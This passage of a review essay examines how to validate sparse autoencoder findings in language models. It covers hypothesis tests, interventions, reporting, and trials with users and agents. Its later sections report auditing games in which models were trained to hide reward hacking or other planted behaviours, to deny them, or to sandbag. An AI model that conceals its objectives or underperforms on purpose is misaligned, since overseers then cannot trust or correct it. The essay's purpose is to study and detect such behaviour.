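The test uses a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of the SAE to mark which of the 20 descriptions apply to each held-out text. A description counts as significant if it predicts the outcome in a regression that includes the other 19, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

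Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others that also don't need the concept specified in advance. BERTopic clusters the embeddings, and a language model names the clusters. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 on each dataset.

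| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The argument for SAEs as discovery tools needs comparisons like this one, which the SAE clearly won. Cost limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training texts, a fraction of the reviews and speeches. But they used the whole training set for the headlines, where the SAE's lead over them was largest.

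Although 45 of the 60 hypotheses, or 75 percent, were confirmed, the other 15 aren't necessarily false, because a true hypothesis can fail this test if it overlaps with another on the list. The confirmed ones may also be weak. Used alone to pick the more popular of two headlines, each significant hypothesis had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The confirmation rate also falls further down the list. When Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant. Of these, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to the two parties, which suggests that most of the 33 added something new.

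Movva and colleagues also worked out how good a description has to be for a latent's connection with the outcome to carry over to it. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(description doesn't apply), P(latent inactive))

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. Suppose a latent with S = 0.16 is active on 5 percent of headlines, and its description fits about as many. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the latent's S and the description's S differ by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the description's S is at least 0.055. If both are 0.8, the difference can be as large as 0.21, and the description may have no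 connection with clicks. Because the difference can be this large in the worst case, researchers have to test the description itself.

### Testing thousands of latents at once

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, presents a method for economists with a few hundred texts, such as open answers from a survey experiment. Carlson uses an existing SAE for a language model instead of training one on the texts, and records which of about 10,000 latents are active in each answer. Carlson then tests every latent for a difference between groups, such as people who did and did not receive some information.

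The base-rate problem is the same as for genes. If the information affects 100 of 10,000 latents, 83 percent of the hits at a threshold of 0.05 are false, even if the tests detect all 100. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure isn't an obvious remedy, because latents depend on one another in complicated ways. The false discovery rate, which the procedure is designed to control, is also an average over repeated studies. If many latents respond to the same chance pattern in the sample, false hits come in groups, so a researcher may get none in most studies and many in a few.

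Carlson therefore controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and a limit of 5 percent, a researcher who finds 60 hits can be 95 percent confident that at most four are false. The method estimates the dependence between latents by resampling the data. Carlson proves that it works in large samples even when there are far more latents than texts, as long as k is small. A variant limits the chance that the share of false hits exceeds a chosen value.

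The SAE was trained on other data, so the researcher hasn't chosen the latents by looking at the answers and can use the whole sample for the test. But a significant result only shows that a numbered latent is active more often in one group. To claim that the group talked more about politics, the researcher also needs an accurate description of what the latent represents. Ready-made descriptions are often poor on new kinds of text, so Carlson has a language model write a new one from the texts under study and scores it on texts held back for this purpose.

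*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the false discovery rate (FDR) with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that serve as null controls. It tests an SAE on Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Of 512 latents, 129 pass at an FDR of 10 percent, so about 13 of them may be false discoveries. The paper concludes that the other 75 percent carry no relevant signal, but a latent can also fail because its effect is weak or because another latent carries the same information.

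The paper tests only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents because the method needs more texts than latents to estimate the correlations. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the other 98 percent, which includes the rare latents that someone searching for unusual behaviour would care about most. The copies also come from a Gaussian distribution, a crude model for latents that are usually zero. The paper reports accuracy only on the sentences used for fitting, so the 129 latents still need a test on new sentences.

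### Do discovery scores predict interventions?

All of these methods detect associations, but many researchers want to change a model's behaviour by steering with a latent or switching it off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) examines whether such associations predict the effects of these interventions. They might not. Suppose two latents are always active together and equally strongly, but the network's output depends only on the second. The first latent correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

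Guo and colleagues used SAEs on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. They selected latents with a statistical importance score and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then made two predictions of what an intervention would do to the probability of the correct answer. One came from a probe, which measures how this probability varies with the latent across ordinary prompts. The other was the attribution:

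α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the activations, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to them, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output F is to small changes in each activation. The attribution needs only one backward pass through the network per prompt, so it takes little compute.

For the latents selected this way, the attribution was typically 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the probe's prediction. In a related test on latents chosen for their large probe coefficients, small steering experiments matched the attribution almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token of the prompt. Many latents are active only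 on earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as wrong.

The methods also often missed the latent with the largest steering effect. In 28 comparisons, the attribution identified it 16 times, the importance score 3 times and the probe once. But the attribution describes the effects of small changes, and when the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation, its prediction was off by more than half for most latents. It is best used as a second stage, to choose which latents to test with a full intervention.

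Guo and colleagues still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. Their result is similar to the one for MELK. The gene's activity correlates with cell division in tumours, but disabling it has little effect on growth.

### What counts as an orthogonal assay for a latent?

The right follow-up depends on the claim. A latent might lead researchers to hypothesize that surprising headlines get more clicks. That is a claim about readers, so no experiment on the language model can confirm it. To test whether a model uses the concept of surprise to choose its next word, researchers have to intervene on the model, not just collect new headlines. The table lists possible follow-ups, the errors each can expose, and the errors each may still share with the original finding.

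| Follow-up | Errors it can expose | Errors it may share |
|---|---|---|
| The same latent on new texts | Chance patterns in the first sample | Texts the latent misses, a wrong description |
| New texts labelled without the SAE | A wrong description, texts the latent misses | Errors of the labelling model, peculiarities of the source |
| Switching off or steering with the latent | Associations that the network doesn't use | A direction that mixes several concepts |
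| A latent from a retrained SAE | Accidents of one training run | Distortions caused by the training loss |
| Rewritten inputs or outside data | Most errors of the SAE | Other differences that come with the rewriting or the new source |

The first of these is like a retest with the same RNA molecule. A latent for harmful requests that doesn't activate on requests in French will miss them in any new sample too. Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by having the language model label the held-out texts from the description alone. But they also used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to help choose the best description for each latent, so an error in how it interprets a description could affect both steps. Human labels for a few hundred texts would test for such errors.

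Interventions seem the most convincing, but they too can have off-target effects. If a latent's direction partly overlaps with those of other concepts, switching it off disturbs those concepts too, and the output may change for a reason unrelated to the description. Researchers can adapt Lin and colleagues' controls by making changes of the same size along random directions and those of unrelated latents, which should have little effect, and along a direction already known to matter, which should have a large one. They should also measure a specific predicted change, such as a switch from one country's language to another's, which is much harder to produce by accident than a decline in accuracy. Almost any strong disturbance will make a model's answers worse, just as almost any damage slows a cell's growth, so a decline in accuracy is weak evidence.

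Retraining with another seed corresponds to using the second reagent, and agreement between runs rules out some accidents. But every run uses the same loss, which can favour one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for the colour and the shape, so the combined latent could appear in every run. The early reference sets of essential genes had the same weakness because they relied on RNA interference alone.

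The most independent tests don't involve the SAE. To test a claim about a model, a researcher can rewrite prompts so that they differ only in the concept and compare the model's answers. A claim about readers can be tested with an experiment on people. The headlines that Movva and colleagues used came from a website that had randomly shown visitors one of two headlines for the same article. Those experiments show which headline did better but not why, since the two usually differed in several ways. To test the effect of surprise, someone would have to write pairs of headlines that differ in surprise and as little as possible in anything else, then show them to new readers.

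### Reporting how many candidates were examined

Readers can learn little from these follow-ups if they see only the successes. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that apply interpretability methods to machine learning in genomics. They used a language model to extract information from each paper, and its answers matched a human check of 100 papers in 98 percent of cases. In 86 percent of the surveyed papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81 percent, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments. Most papers described one to three cases in which the method agreed with known biology, typically without reporting how many cases the researchers had examined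 or whether any had failed.

Zhou and colleagues then showed that such cases can be misleading. They applied five methods to networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and compared the positions each method highlighted with the known binding sites. Every method did reasonably well for one protein with a long and distinctive site. For two others, the highlighted positions rarely matched the known sites, but individual examples with a perfect match were still easy to find.

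The same can happen with latents. Suppose 2 percent of the latents in an SAE would look convincing by accident. A researcher who browses 150 latents will find three of these on average, enough for a typical figure in a paper. It would be better evidence if the researcher chose three hits at random, tested them, and confirmed all three. But the tool's confirmation rate could still plausibly be as low as 37 percent, because a tool with that rate would produce three successes out of three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

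A paper that presents latents as discoveries should therefore state how many latents the researchers screened, how many passed the first threshold, how many they followed up and how they chose those, and how many held up. For latents that failed, it should also give the power of the test, so that readers can tell a refuted hypothesis from one that the experiment was too small to confirm. This takes a few sentences. Readers can compare Movva and colleagues' method with one that succeeded 24 times because the paper reports 15 failures along with its 45 successes.

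## Comparing people who work with and without the tool

A hypothesis that holds up on new data is only weak evidence for the tool behind it, because the analyst might have reached the hypothesis just as quickly without it. In a trial, the experimenter tests this directly by giving comparable people the same data, giving only some of them the tool, and comparing what they find.

### Counting insights

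Researchers who evaluate data visualisations usually measure how quickly and accurately people complete set tasks. These tasks don't measure whether a program helps people notice something they weren't looking for. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, therefore let people explore freely and counted what they noticed. The data came from microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Thirty people with degrees in biological fields each used one of five programs on one of three datasets, with two people for each combination. None had used their program before, so each got a 15-minute tutorial. They then thought aloud while exploring the data, and stopped when they felt they would learn nothing more.

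The researchers videotaped the sessions and counted each distinct observation about the data as one insight. A biology expert rated each insight's value from 1 to 5. A remark such as "Gene A is high in experiment B" would score 1 or 2, an insight about a particular process would score 3, and one that created, confirmed or refuted a hypothesis would score 4 or 5. The researchers also recorded how long each insight took, whether it was correct, and whether it answered a question the participant had listed beforehand.

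Users of Spotfire, a commercial program, had the most insights and the highest total value. GeneSpring, which had the most features, had a significantly lower total value, and two of its six users gave up after 45 minutes of trying to learn it. Results also depended on the dataset. The Hierarchical Clustering Explorer had the lowest totals overall but the best results on a comparison of three influenza viruses, including five unexpected insights. It did badly on the other two datasets, where the order of the columns mattered, because it rearranges columns by similarity. Its users could have switched this off, but the tutorial hadn't mentioned the option and none asked.

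The participants' own estimates were only a rough guide to how much they had learned. On data from lupus patients, Spotfire users gained about the same insight as users of Clusterview, a much simpler program, but felt they had learned much more. With both commercial programs, people's estimates kept rising after they had stopped reporting anything new.

Saraiya and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Coding the tapes is slow, and few experts can rate the insights. Sessions typically lasted less than two hours, whereas biologists study their own data for weeks or months. The participants had no personal stake in the data and mostly noticed broad trends. Experienced biologists did no better than novices, and the researchers blame programs that failed to link the numbers to biological knowledge.

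The scoring has problems too. Two new hypotheses can earn the same ten points as ten trivial observations, and a hypothesis earns its points before anyone has tested it. Participants formed three hypotheses with Spotfire and two with Clusterview, which is too few to compare the programs on their most valuable results. Researchers also define and measure insight in different ways, as Smuc, Mayr and colleagues (2009) point out in *To score or not to score?*, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

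### Clusterings and the discoveries people make with them

Grimmer and King (2011), in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*, asked researchers to judge clusterings of documents they knew well. Grimmer and King's program applies dozens of clustering methods to a collection and draws a map on which each clustering is a point, with similar ones close together. Points in between represent averages of nearby clusterings. The user moves around the map to look for a useful grouping.

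To test the program, Grimmer and King recruited two scholars who had spent months reading documents for their projects, one on immigration and one on media coverage of genetic testing. Each scholar studied six clusterings of their own documents for about half an hour. Two came from the map, two from k-means and two from a newer method. The scholar then chose the more informative clustering in each of the 15 possible pairs. In both cases, one of the map's clusterings beat all five others.

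This result could still be luck. If the scholars had ranked six equally good clusterings at random, there would have been a one-in-nine chance that both put one of the map's two first. The map's other clustering came only fourth for the immigration documents. Grimmer and King spent about an hour choosing the map's two clusterings, and they describe no similar search among the results of the other methods. They consider this choice a handicap for the map, since the scholars could have chosen better for themselves. Even so, a fairer trial would have given someone an hour to pick the best k-means results.

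Grimmer and King also followed up one discovery on new data. While exploring 200 press releases from Senator Frank Lautenberg, they noticed a group that mocked the opposing party. In a standard theory of Congress, members seek re-election by claiming credit, advertising themselves and taking positions. The theory has no category for this "partisan taunting". Assistants then coded 500 press releases by hand, and Grimmer and King used these to estimate that taunts made up 27 percent of the 64,033 releases that senators issued between 2005 and 2007. As they had predicted, senators taunted more in states where their own party was strong. The new category is clearly useful, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether someone who simply read the 200 releases would have noticed it too.

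### Topic models for content analysis

Social scientists often sort large collections of documents into categories that they develop as they read. In *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 people to four groups of 15 and gave each person an hour to do this with bills from the US Congress. One group had no topic model. The other three each saw topics from a different model: LDA, a supervised version of LDA that adapts to the user's labels, and the contextualised topic model (CTM), a neural model that also uses sentence embeddings. In every group, a classifier learned from the user's labels, suggested which document to read next and predicted labels for the rest. The researchers compared these predictions with political scientists' categories, using the adjusted Rand index and two similar measures.

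All three groups with topics did better than the group without, and the CTM group did best. Coherence scores would not have predicted this. In a simulation that used ready-made labels instead of people, CTM also came first on a collection of newsgroup posts, although its average NPMI there was the lowest of five topic models, at −0.09.

However, the topic models also helped the classifier, which received each document's topic proportions as input in the groups with topics. In the simulation, which involved no users, this input was enough for the classifier to do better with most topic models than without one. The user study therefore shows that the whole system works better with topics, but not how much people learned from reading them.

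A later study from much of the same team measured learning more directly. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, asked 120 people questions that required combining several documents, such as how US governments manage land use. The participants answered before and after exploring either summaries of bills or 2,000 science fiction plots that a language model had written. For each collection, 15 people used each of four tools:

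- **LDA**.
- **TopicGPT** and **LLooM**, in which a language model writes the topics.
- **BASS**, in which users accept or rewrite a language model's suggestions.

Answers generally moved closer to the reference answers, but on automatic similarity scores the tools mostly did not differ significantly. Human judges, who didn't know which tool had helped to produce an answer, did see differences. They chose the better of two answers, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a strength s for each tool:

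P(answer from tool A beats answer from tool B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If one tool is twice as strong as another, its answers should win two comparisons out of three. BASS was strongest on both collections. LDA was weakest on the bills, while TopicGPT did poorly on the science fiction, where it produced only one very general topic and three subtopics.

In the second round, everyone could also use a search box, and no group had the search box alone, so some or all of the improvement may have come from searching. The bills were also a poor test of discovery. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the topics without showing it any documents, more than 95 percent of its guesses for the bills were among the official topics, compared with none for the science fiction.

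### Auditing games

For SAEs, the closest equivalent of these trials is the auditing game, in which one team trains a language model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With one target and four teams, this result can't show how much SAEs contributed. Marks has also remarked that plain semantic search did well in an exercise of this kind, which is a reason not to attribute the teams' success entirely to SAEs.

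People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts each game with no memory of the last. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 target models. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, always with the same limit on how much it could write. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

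| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, an additional language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without this help, they did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs helped little on any type of target, though they did help with one behaviour, scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one version of this target, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance led it to ask about the subject. But it succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and 15 times with each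 of two methods that don't use activations.

A useful latent did not always lead to the right guess. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The SAE was also at some disadvantage because it reported latents only for 50 general prompts. Running it on prompts that the agent chose might have given better clues.

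In another game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors did not try SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken a lot of time and effort. After the game, the researchers applied ready-made SAEs to two models they now knew were underperforming, and remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors. Someone who knows the answer can easily recognise a latent as a clue, but might have overlooked it among hundreds of others during the game.

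Activation oracles have also done better than other interpretability tools at uncovering a model's secrets. One test in *Activation Oracles* (2025) used a model that had learned to keep a word secret. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best competing interpretability method.

### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range 2 to 9 for code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the first was not the maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

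An AI agent searched a model's answers to real users' prompts for odd behaviour like this and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The results provided true and false claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15.

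Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the comparison condition, it saw only the conversation. In the others, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- **An SAE**, which listed the 15 most active latents, with descriptions, at up to 32 tokens per call.
- **An activation oracle**.
- **A natural-language autoencoder**, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

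The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and how much the predictor could use it. For the SAE, the range was −0.005 to +0.004. None of these differences was statistically significant. A second target model and predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result.

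Some of the tools' outputs led the predictor to the right answer, but others misled it or left out what mattered. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but they almost never linked the two. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6 percent of cases. In auditing games, by contrast, a tool can often reveal the planted flaw by showing a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt.

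Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor steer with latents or switch them off, because that would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. The test also covers only behaviour that people can explain by editing prompts, without any interpretability tool. Marks, who supervised the study, had thought the tools might help with such behaviour, and he now considers them less reliable. He had expected them to be more useful where editing prompts is impractical, as when a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's post about the study, adds that Anthropic's reports on its new models often use such tools without comparing them with simply reading the conversation. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

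Defenders of SAEs could object that the predictor only had to judge given hypotheses, whereas SAEs are meant to suggest new ones. Karvonen and colleagues address this with a small experiment on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

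One of these cases was rhyme planning, which Peng and colleagues cite as a success for SAEs. The older Claude model had the right idea among its first three guesses 8 times out of 10, and the newer one every time. Both models predate the paper with the four cases, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues had described rhyme planning in 2025, so the guesses may have come from training data. The experiment also started from behaviour that someone had already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many conversations for unusual tool outputs is a different and legitimate use.

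### Comparison groups, targets and costs

The comparison group should have the best tools that people would otherwise use, and the best alternatives to SAEs are changing. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that the team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was finding it tractable to translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such translation tools to monitor its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A trial that compares SAEs only with ordinary chat would therefore leave out an important alternative.

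Participants will know which tool they are using, and may try harder with a new one. Experimenters could check for this by giving another group the same SAE with its descriptions shuffled among the latents. If that group did equally well, the benefit could not have come from the information in the descriptions.

Detecting a moderate benefit takes far more than four teams. If a tool raised the chance of success from 35 to 50 percent, a trial would need about 170 teams with the tool and 170 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at p < 0.05. AI agents make so many games affordable, but repeating a game with the same target can't replace using different targets. Let τ be the standard deviation of the tool's true benefit across targets. The standard error of the average benefit over m targets is then at least

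τ / √m

however often the agent investigates each one. If τ is 30 percentage points, the standard error is at least 30 points with one target and 8 points with 14.

A trial also measures how well the participants use the tool. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs where the basic version of text continuation was available, the agent never used it. GeneSpring's users might have done much better after a week's training. If the intended users are specialists who will work with SAEs every day, a trial with beginners will probably underestimate the benefit.

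Time spent preparing the tool is part of its cost. Suppose an analyst can confirm four patterns in ten hours without a tool and six with it, but setting up the tool takes 40 hours. The cost of each additional finding is

(cost with tool − cost without tool) / (findings with tool − findings without tool)

For one analyst, this is 40/2, or 20 hours per additional pattern, compared with 2.5 hours per pattern without the tool. If 20 analysts share the same set-up, it falls to 40/40, or one hour. This favours ready-made SAEs for widely used models over SAEs trained for a single investigation. Where prompt edits can explain a behaviour, though, they are a cheap alternative even to a ready-made SAE. Each complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent cost about $1.90 in language model fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.
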